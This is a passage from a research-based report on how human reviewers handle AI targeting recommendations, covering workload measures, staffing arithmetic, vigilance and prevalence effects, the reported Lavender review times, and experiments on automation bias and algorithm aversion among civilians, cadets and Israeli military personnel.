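Overload also affects what people do with the information they read. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that did not fit. An overloaded analyst who has settled on "missile launcher" might ignore the picture of the water tanker's hose in the same way.

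Cummings and Thornburg (2011) warn in *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain*, a paper about electricity grids, that more sensors and more algorithms to process their data will not necessarily reduce operators' workload, because someone still has to put the results together.

### How researchers measure workload

The most common method is to ask people. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, counts emotional as well as cognitive demands as mental workload, and the standard questionnaire covers both. This is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates six scales from 0 to 100. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, so the weights add up to 15.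 The score is:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Here are invented answers from an analyst after a busy hour of reviewing recommendations:

| Scale | What it covers | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, searching, deciding | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Feeling rushed | 90 | 4 | 360 |
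| Performance | How badly the task went | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Frustration | Stress, irritation, discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The products add up to 1,070, which gives a score of 71. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 57. Others use only part of the questionnaire. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026), seven people rated three of the scales from 1 to 5 after a simulated drone task lasting about five minutes. The ratings were lower with an AI assistant, but they are not comparable with full NASA-TLX scores, and the task was too short to measure workload over a whole shift.

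A questionnaire at the end of a shift gives one number for the whole period, so it can hide a frantic ten minutes. People's ratings can also differ from their results. In *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis done with Saab, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) gave six people an easy and a harder version of a memory task. All six thought their performance had dropped by more than it had. One scored just as well on the harder version but rated that performance 70 per cent lower. In target review, a reviewer who approves everything without looking may also truthfully report a low workload.

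Another method is to add a second, less important task and measure how well the person does it. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Army on testing cockpit technology, gives the example of a pilot who answers radio prompts while flying. As flying gets harder, the answers become slower or less accurate. In a simpler version, researchers time how long the person takes to press a key after a "ready" prompt appears. The second task shows how much capacity the main task leaves, but it also uses some of that capacity, and people may give it more attention than they should.

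Sensors can record workload without the analyst having to answer questions. According to Roth and colleagues, heart measures and brain activity correlate best with workload, while pupil size and the number and length of gaze fixations give mixed results. Gaze is a better measure of where people are looking than of how hard they are working. Stress, emotion and tiredness affect many of the same signals, so a racing heart may mean that the analyst is frightened, and researchers have to compare each person's readings with that person's own baseline. Roth and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure. Even a good combination would not measure the share of wrong recommendations that the analyst catches, because a calm analyst with a light workload can still approve a wrong one.

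### Utilisation and waiting

Utilisation is the time a person spends actively working on tasks divided by the time available. An analyst who spends 42 minutes of an hour on reviews has a utilisation of 70 per cent. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance got significantly worse when utilisation exceeded 70 per cent. The paper calls utilisation a gross measure because it treats all busy time alike. For example, 42 minutes of comparing satellite pictures counts the same as 42 minutes of typing up results.

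Queueing theory offers one reason to leave some time free. Suppose a single reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and take varying times. In the standard textbook model, the average wait before a review starts is:

wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If reviews take ten minutes on average, a case waits ten minutes at 50 per cent utilisation, 23 minutes at 70 per cent and 90 minutes at 90 per cent. A moving target may be somewhere else by then, and the growing queue pressures the reviewer to hurry.

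Cummings and Mitchell studied how waiting time limits the number of drones one person can supervise. An older formula divides the time a drone can be left alone by the time the operator needs to attend to it, and adds one. If a drone needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes alone, one person can handle 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 drones. But drones also wait while the operator attends to others or fails to notice that they need help. If this adds two minutes, the limit falls to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation with four drones, including waiting time cut the predicted limit by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting occurred because operators didn't notice that a drone needed help.

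In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings later used busy time as a running measure of workload. In their simulation with 74 participants, vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. So a busy reviewer may take longer both to notice a new case and to get to it.

### The missile-retargeting experiments

Mary Cummings and colleagues used a simulation of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk to look for the point at which military operators become overloaded. Operators can redirect this cruise missile in flight, which they could not do with earlier versions. Each of the 42 participants, all Navy personnel, watched 8, 12 or 16 missiles on two screens, one showing a map and the other a table of which missiles could reach which targets. The missiles flew themselves, but when an urgent target appeared, the operator had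 to choose a missile to send to it. New targets appeared every four minutes in the slow condition and every two minutes in the fast one.

Participants performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both speeds. Each condition had only 13 or 14 people, but the result is consistent with studies of air traffic controllers, whose performance dropped at a similar number of aircraft. The experiment also supported 70 per cent utilisation as a warning level.

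The findings on situation awareness are less consistent. Cummings and colleagues report that it was significantly worse with 16 missiles. An earlier paper on the same 42 people, *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), found no significant difference between workload levels. It tested awareness with questions in a chat window, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, and suggested that the questions might not have been sensitive enough.

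The chat window also served as the second task, and workload was measured by how long participants took to answer. The researchers repeatedly told participants that chat was their least important job, but many answered every message before dealing with an urgent target. Those who were still typing ten seconds after an alert tended to have lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Cummings had not planned this analysis and treats it as exploratory. The result is still relevant to people who review targets because chat was a main way Navy ships communicated with each other during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

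The limit of 12 to 16 missiles cannot be converted into a number of recommendations per hour, because the participants decided which missile should go to a target and the experiment did not test whether they would notice that a target was wrong. Limits also depend on the task. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) puts the limit at five armed drones for a mission against air defences. Operators on that mission did well at low workload whatever decision support they had, but their performance fell at high workload, so an interface that passes a test at low workload may still fail when operators are busier.

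### How many minutes per recommendation?

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and 20 reviewers are always on duty. Together they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes, or 28.8 minutes per recommendation. If two people must review every case, each reviewer has 14.4 minutes per case. If managers also cap reviewing at 70 per cent of time on duty, that falls to 14.4 × 0.7, or about 10 minutes. With only five reviewers on duty under the same rules, each has about 2.5 minutes.

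| Recommendations in 24 hours | Reviewers on duty | Time per reviewer per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | about 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 2.5 minutes |
| 5,000 | 20 | about 2 minutes |
| 5,000 | 5 | about 30 seconds |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for rest days and illness. The workload can also rise well above the average. If half of the 1,000 recommendations arrive within four hours, 20 reviewers have about 3.4 minutes per case. At the US Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 25 seconds.

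How much a reviewer can check in this time depends on the case. Suppose a reviewer assessing the suspected missile launcher needs 30 seconds to examine the current image, a minute to compare it with last week's, a minute to look for protected places nearby and two minutes to read the intelligence report behind the nomination, for a total of four and a half minutes. A reviewer with ten minutes can do all of this and query something. A reviewer with 2.5 minutes can do everything except read the report. A reviewer with 30 seconds can examine only the current image, which is the evidence the software used to produce the label.

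### The report of 20-second reviews

The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, Israel's system for rating people as possible militants. In April 2024, +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said that an officer would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The investigation also reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army had checked a sample of several hundred results and found about 90 per cent of them correct.

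If those figures are right, the check was almost useless against the most likely kind of error. Confirming that the person is a man would catch a recommendation that wrongly named a woman, but not one that named a male civilian with suspicious-looking phone contacts. Twenty seconds also leaves little time to check the records behind the score.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that reviews were so short.

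These accounts are partly compatible. The rules may have required a full examination that some officers did not carry out. The 20 seconds may also cover only one step, after which other people located the person, chose a weapon and estimated civilian deaths. Those later steps might not have checked whether the person belonged to an armed group. Records of when each officer opened and approved each case could show how long the reviews took, but nobody has published them.

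In the staffing example, 20 reviewers on duty would need 37 days to get through 37,000 names if two of them spent ten minutes on each. If one reviewer spent 20 seconds on each name, the same 20 would need about ten hours. An army that wanted the whole list within days would have had to find many more reviewers, accept a much shorter check or leave most of the names unreviewed.

### Long quiet periods

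On other shifts, a team may wait for hours with little to review, or approve a long run of recommendations that are all correct. Psychologists have studied this kind of watchkeeping since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. Within about half an hour, they were missing more of them than at the start.

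Although vigilance declines in these tasks, people often give them high workload scores on the NASA-TLX, because it takes effort to keep watching a screen where almost nothing happens. A commander who sees an empty queue may therefore wrongly assume that the reviewers are fresh.

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), an MIT thesis on people supervising unmanned vehicles, found that long periods of low workload did not necessarily hurt performance. The operators kept themselves busier than the task required. During quiet periods, a reviewer of targeting recommendations might usefully reread the evidence for earlier approvals.

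Underused operators can also interfere too much. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a civilian study of remote supervision of automated vehicles, found that operators monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could briefly manage nine. With only three, they tended to micro-manage and often misjudged when a vehicle needed help. Operators who review too few targeting recommendations might similarly reject sound ones, though nobody has published a test of this.

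### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a rested reviewer is more likely to miss something rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. After many pictures without a tool, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say they have found one.

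Experienced reviewers also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues reported that radiologists missed 12 per cent of breast cancers in a test where half of the cases had cancer, and 30 per cent when the researchers mixed the same kind of cases into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

For a reviewer, the rare item is a wrong recommendation. If Wolfe and colleagues' percentages held for target review, 1,000 recommendations would turn out as follows.

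| Wrong recommendations | Share missed | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

More accurate software still leads to fewer wrong approvals, but reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Between the second and third rows, the software's errors fall by a factor of ten, while the errors reviewers miss fall by a factor of only about five, because the catch rate drops from 84 to 70 per cent. A commander who buys better software and keeps the same reviewers should therefore expect a lower catch rate.

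The percentages may not carry over. The miss rate could be higher because a tool is visible in the picture, whereas a wrong recommendation may look just like a correct one until someone reads the report behind it. But a reviewer who knows that people's lives depend on the answer might search for longer than a laboratory volunteer. Planting known errors among the real recommendations makes errors less rare for the reviewer and provides a way to measure the catch rate.

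### Displays that respond to gaze or workload

Some designers want displays that detect when an operator is overloaded or has missed something. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested such a display with 25 people from university military programmes and a veterans' association, most of them cadets. Each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using several large screens and managing three drones. An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze on the main map. The display added a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the commander did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds.

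Each participant did one run with the cues and one without. Scores combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. Overall, scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the order of the runs mattered. People who started without the cues did much better on their second run, when they had the cues, while those who started with them did about equally well on both runs.

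Practice may explain this. If the cues and practice from the first run helped about equally, people who got the cues second would gain from both in that run. For people who got the cues first, practice would offset the loss of the cues in the second run. The results would look similar if the cues helped only people who already knew the task. An experiment in which each person did a single run could distinguish these explanations.

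The cues had no significant effect on how quickly people made their first decision after an interruption. In complex situations the median was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, but the times varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. In interviews, 88 per cent said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and may have worked unconsciously, but it is also a reason to doubt that the cues caused the whole improvement.

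Hallenberg and Palmgren tested a map that enlarged important targets and faded the rest, much like the dimmed display in St John and colleagues' naval experiment. Five of the six participants had operational military experience, and the sixth was an engineer who knew the system. In each one-minute round, black rings appeared around 5 of 150 targets every ten seconds, and the participant had to click on those targets. The filter highlighted three of the five and faded the other two. To raise the workload, the researchers played spoken letters, and participants had to say when a letter matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one two back.

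Without the letter task, four of the six participants scored higher with the filter. With the easier letter task, three did better with the filter and three did better without it. With the harder one, four did better with the filter, one did worse and one scored the same. The thesis concludes that the filter helps under high workload, but the evidence is weak. Even if the filter made no difference, at least four of the five participants whose scores differed would do better with it by chance almost one time in five.

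When participants also had the letter task, they missed none of the highlighted targets, but they found the faded targets harder to spot than unfaded ones on the ordinary map. The filter therefore directed their attention to whatever was ranked as important. The researchers chose the highlighted targets by hand and told participants to assume that the ranking was correct, so the test did not show what overloaded operators miss when the ranking is wrong. Several operators doubted the ranking anyway and wanted to know its basis.

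A display that responds to workload also needs a reliable signal of it. Cummings and colleagues judged in the mid-2000s that body signals were too noisy, and differed too much between people, to control a system in the field. Conklin and colleagues write that laboratory systems now estimate workload with better than 90 per cent accuracy but need eye trackers or body sensors, which would be impractical on a submarine. They propose estimating workload from data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 tracked contacts, or three or more manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high workload. The software would then handle more of the minor cyber alerts itself and show the crew only the riskiest. They have not yet tested whether these rules predict how well people review alerts.

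A targeting cell could use the length of its queue in a similar way, but the software would then take over the most work when people had the least time to notice its mistakes. Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly requiring the operator to review a sample. An audit can correct a wrongly dismissed printer warning the next day, but it cannot undo a strike. A targeting cell that falls behind would therefore do better to let recommendations wait or expire than to let the software approve them.

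## When operators trust the recommendation too much or too little

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong recommendation or reject a sound one. Critics of AI targeting worry mainly about wrong approvals, and many expect reviewers to start approving recommendations without scrutiny. In the largest experiment with military personnel, however, participants approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from software than when it came from people. How much this result contradicts the critics depends on what the experiment measured.

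### Measuring reliance

In many experiments on reliance, a person makes a judgement, sees advice and then gives a final answer. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person changes their first answer. Researchers can record it without knowing the correct answer, but it doesn't distinguish corrected mistakes from new ones. Two other measures do. The correction rate is the share of wrong first judgements that a person changes after correct advice. The resistance rate is the share of correct first judgements that a person keeps after wrong advice.

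Suppose two analysts each disagree with the software about 100 images, and the software is right about 60 of them.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice (60 images) | 45 | 33 |
| Accepts wrong advice (40 images) | 10 | 22 |
| Switch rate | 55% | 55% |
| Correction rate | 75% | 55% |
| Resistance rate | 75% | 45% |
| Correct final answers | 75 | 51 |

Both analysts switch equally often, but B accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. Researchers need to measure both correction and resistance, because an analyst who accepts every recommendation has a correction rate of 100 per cent but a resistance rate of zero.

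Of these measures, the resistance rate is the closest to the catch rate in target review, but the two can differ because a reviewer who sees the recommendation first may never form a separate judgement to defend.

In other experiments, researchers show everyone the same recommendation but tell some people that it came from software and others that it came from a human analyst. The difference in approvals shows which source people prefer, but not whether they approve too many recommendations from both.

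### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

The largest experiment on this subject used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They learned to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail, and practised on five aircraft with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

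The interface was a survey form. After each answer, a line of text gave a second opinion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described that source as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

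Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Extensive testing raised that rate by less than two percentage points for both the algorithm and the human analyst. Participants did not generally prefer the algorithm; they switched most often for the analyst when the source had been extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the source was still in testing. Those with little trust in AI switched about equally often for tested and untested algorithms, so information about a system's reliability may have the least effect on people who distrust AI.

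The best-known result relates the switch rate to knowledge of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining answers about familiarity, experience and factual knowledge. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted switch rate was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that beginners tend to overrate their own competence. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot judge it more accurately.

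The explanation is plausible, but the switch rate is weak evidence for it, because a person who switches more often is not necessarily relying too much. More relevant evidence comes from people who did poorly in the practice rounds. Among those with little AI background, about half of switches corrected a mistake and the rest created one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. However, few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

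The task was also very hard for the participants. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, even though practice had no time limit. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to trust a well-tested adviser. Participants seem to have had some sense of their own ability, since those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched in over 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Some of the apparent automation bias in this experiment may therefore be a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

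### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They emailed all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

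The cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advice.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the civilians followed it in an estimated 18.2 per cent of cases and the cadets in 8.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 and 4.4 to 12.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The lower figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, which the paper also reports, are shares of all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right.)

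Even 18.2 per cent understates how often civilians abandoned a correct answer, because the denominator includes rounds in which they were already wrong and the AI agreed with them. Practice scores of 52 per cent for civilians and 77 per cent for cadets roughly indicate how often their first answers were right. If those scores held in the easier rounds, wrong advice led civilians to give up about 35 per cent of their correct answers and cadets about 11 per cent, giving resistance rates of roughly 65 and 89 per cent.

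The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. It reports that civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent. It concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This analysis was supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The advice was randomly set to be correct half of the time, so the AI should have contradicted about half of the first answers, regardless of the participants' skill.

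The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. That makes 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the AI would have contradicted the participant in about 780 of them. The paper's total is 1,592, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. The 45 per cent figure would then be far too high, and the experiment would not show that aversion was the more common error.

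Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and the use of AI, and the cadets averaged higher on the AI background index, at 0.41 against the civilians' 0.25 on a scale from zero to one. The cadets were also more sceptical, with more disagreeing than agreeing that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians leaned the other way.

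Yet AI background, practice scores, age and sex did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for each person's group. Something else about the cadets must explain the difference, perhaps their military training, the academy's selection of applicants or simply more effort on the task. The timing may also matter, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap is unimportant because the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge. But people's readiness to doubt a machine could change even if the task did not. An academy could test the training directly by giving it to a random half of its cadets first.

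The experiment also leaves out errors of omission. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so they had no chance to notice something the AI gave no advice about.

### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

The study closest to real target review is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a detailed replica of the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios.

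Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader discussing the paper on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) says the added detail in the second experiment was three items of source data. The same reader notes that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, so the reviewer's own attitudes, as well as the source of the information, affected the outcome.

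This study is the best available evidence that military reviewers do not automatically defer to AI, because it has the largest military sample and its interface resembles one in use. But its abstract gives no effect sizes, so the gap could have been two percentage points or twenty. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

The finding is also about approvals, and an officer can approve fewer strikes without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and an officer who cannot tell which ones approves 80. On average, 16 of the approved strikes will be wrong. If the officer becomes suspicious of the software and approves only 60, still without being able to tell, 12 will be wrong. The officer now catches 40 per cent of the errors instead of 20, but one approved strike in five is still wrong, and the officer rejects 32 sound recommendations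 instead of 16. A second officer who approves only the 80 sound recommendations catches every error with the same approval rate the first officer started with.

The comparison with human analysts has a similar limit. If officers approve 95 per cent of recommendations from people and 85 per cent of identical ones from software, they are averse to the software relative to people, but they may still be approving far too many of both. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, meaning that participants did not defer more to AI than to a human source. This does not establish how many wrong recommendations they would approve.

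A lower approval rate does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more profound risk than automation bias, and gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90 per cent of the targets from the human-led process and half of those from the AI system, they would approve 90 strikes a year in the first case and more than 9,000 in the second.

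### Labels that Australian cadets may have ignored

In the aircraft task and the Israeli experiments, the advice came as a separate opinion or report. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put the advice on the video itself. In 2024 they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

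In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels. Others had text labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial product that identifies objects in video, and half of the labels were wrong.

The first 54 participants saw clear video. The labels made no significant difference, and the researchers suspected that people could see too well to need them. They therefore darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 participants. The labels again had no significant effect. The shares of correct decisions were:

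| | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

These numbers are too imprecise to show that labels have no influence. The 54 participants made 648 decisions, or about 216 with each kind of label. The margin of error for the difference between correct and wrong labels is therefore roughly eight percentage points, so the clear-video result is consistent with wrong labels having no effect or causing an error in one decision in ten. With blurred video, the margin is about twelve points.

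Participants may also have had good reason to ignore the labels. A label that is wrong as often as it is right carries no information about whether someone is armed, so ignoring it was a well-calibrated response, not algorithm aversion. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which the paper treats as a sign of how fragile trust is. Dobos and colleagues warn against assuming that AI would have no effect in a real battle.

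For a man in military clothing with a wrong label in clear video, the researchers' model estimates that participants made the correct decision 93.7 per cent of the time when he held a rifle. When he held a camera, the estimate was 32.1 per cent, which means most would have shot him. The researchers deliberately chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers also encounter unfamiliar objects. The papers give the camera result less attention than it deserves, and the longer one describes participants as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate.

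A correct label could have been very useful here, because what the operator saw was misleading. The statistical model estimated one effect of labels for the rifle and the camera combined, so it might not have detected a benefit limited to the camera. Participants mostly remained confident in their decisions even when wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one. An operator who feels sure that the man has a weapon has little reason to consult a label.

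### Why reviewers might behave differently in the field

None of these experiments reproduced the conditions in which critics expect rubber-stamping.

| | In the experiments | In a busy targeting cell |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | Ten aircraft, or 12 video clips | Possibly hundreds over several shifts |
| Accuracy of the advice | Right about half of the time in the aircraft and Australian tasks | About 90 per cent, if the reported check of Lavender is accurate |
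| First judgement | Made before seeing the advice in the aircraft task | Often made after seeing the recommendation |
| Civilian harm | Part of the Israeli scenarios | Possibly another person's job to estimate |
| Observation | Participants know that researchers will study their answers | Reviewers may expect nobody to check |

The accuracy of the advice is probably the most important difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because a reviewer finds few errors when checking an accurate aid. If 98 per cent of recommendations are correct, a reviewer who thoroughly checks 50 will find one error on average, and the other 49 checks will seem wasted. With an aid that is right half the time, the same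 effort finds 25 errors. A reviewer who has seen several hundred correct recommendations could stop checking as reasonably as the Australian participants stopped trusting the labels after one mistake.

That habit takes time to form, so an experiment with ten or twelve decisions is unlikely to detect it. Participants in a short study are also fresh and have no queue of other cases. Some of the Australian trainees found the 20-second clips too slow and felt no urgency.

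Scrutiny is a less convincing explanation for the Israeli results. Another reader of Schneier's page asks whether the personnel behaved differently because researchers were studying them, and contrasts their caution with the reported speed of Lavender reviews. People may well approve fewer strikes when they know somebody will examine their choices. But researchers were studying all the participants, whether their intelligence came from humans or AI, so scrutiny would not by itself create a gap between the two groups. It could create one if participants thought distrusting AI was the respectable answer.

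Participants were most averse to AI when they knew that a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. If an interface used in the field doesn't show the estimate of civilian harm alongside the recommendation, or if the estimate is too low, the reviewer loses the information that seems to prompt the most caution.

Some differences could make real reviewers more careful than participants. An officer who approves a wrong strike may cause deaths and face an investigation and lasting guilt, while a volunteer who misidentifies an aircraft in a survey risks none of these. The rate of over-reliance in the experiments therefore cannot be treated as a minimum for the field.

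### The case for each side

Testimony from reviewers and the experiments both offer some support for concerns about over-reliance. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024) reports that Israeli officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets, and the American artillery targeter who came to click "accept, accept, accept" described something similar. In the experiments, civilians followed wrong AI advice in nearly a fifth of cases and cadets in about a twelfth, although they could see enough of the aircraft to know better and had been given no reason to trust the AI. Longer shifts, more accurate advice and less time would probably increase over-reliance.

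An experiment on the final decision would also miss whatever the software had determined before the officer looked, as in Talbert's triage trap. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that AI moves sensing, targeting and elements of judgement deeper into the system.

Shereshevsky replies that scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and overlook research that finds people reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The best test so far found that reluctance in the armed forces at the centre of the controversy. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment in which US service members could also be sceptical of working alongside AI, though it measured their stated willingness rather than what they did with advice. Excessive scepticism can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues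 classify the USS Vincennes' downing of an Iranian airliner as algorithm aversion because, they say, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected its output.

This side can also explain the testimony without automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures might call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Reviewers who follow such procedures would approve almost everything while privately doubting much of it. The fault would lie with the commanders who accepted the error rate and set the pace. A better interface can help reviewers who misjudge the evidence, but it can do little when they are under orders to approve.

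Current evidence suggests that officers do not defer to AI simply because it is AI. The argument that they will stop checking after weeks of mostly accurate recommendations is stronger than the experimental case against it, because nobody has tested military reviewers over such a period. But this argument also has limited support, mainly from civilian research and a few interviews that do not show how often the same officers approved recommendations from human analysts.

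### An experiment that could settle the dispute

In a decisive experiment, serving targeting staff would work full shifts on a replica of the interface for at least a week. The researchers would know the right answer to every case. They would give all the staff the same cases and evidence but vary three things independently: whether the screen named software or a human analyst as the source of the recommendations, whether 80 or 98 per cent of the recommendations were correct, and whether staff had ten minutes or 30 seconds to review each one. They would then count the wrong recommendations that staff approved and the correct ones they rejected.

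| Main problem | Wrong recommendations approved | Sound recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More when the source is software | Fewer when the source is software |
| Algorithm aversion | No more when the source is software | More when the source is software |
| Overwork | More when time is short, whatever the source | No consistent difference between sources |
| Complacency after long accurate runs | More with the 98 per cent source, increasingly so over the week | Fewer as the week goes on |

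The failures in the last two rows would also occur with human analysts. If the results matched those rows, warning reviewers about AI would help little, and an armed force would do better to hire more reviewers or rotate them more often. To separate bias from obedience, the researchers could also tell half the staff that their commander expected a certain number of approvals per shift.

Comparing the first day with the last would be especially informative, because the participants in *Black Box Warfare* were cautious about a system they had just encountered, while the officers who described deferring to software had been using it during a war.

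## Showing confidence, reasons and the age of the data

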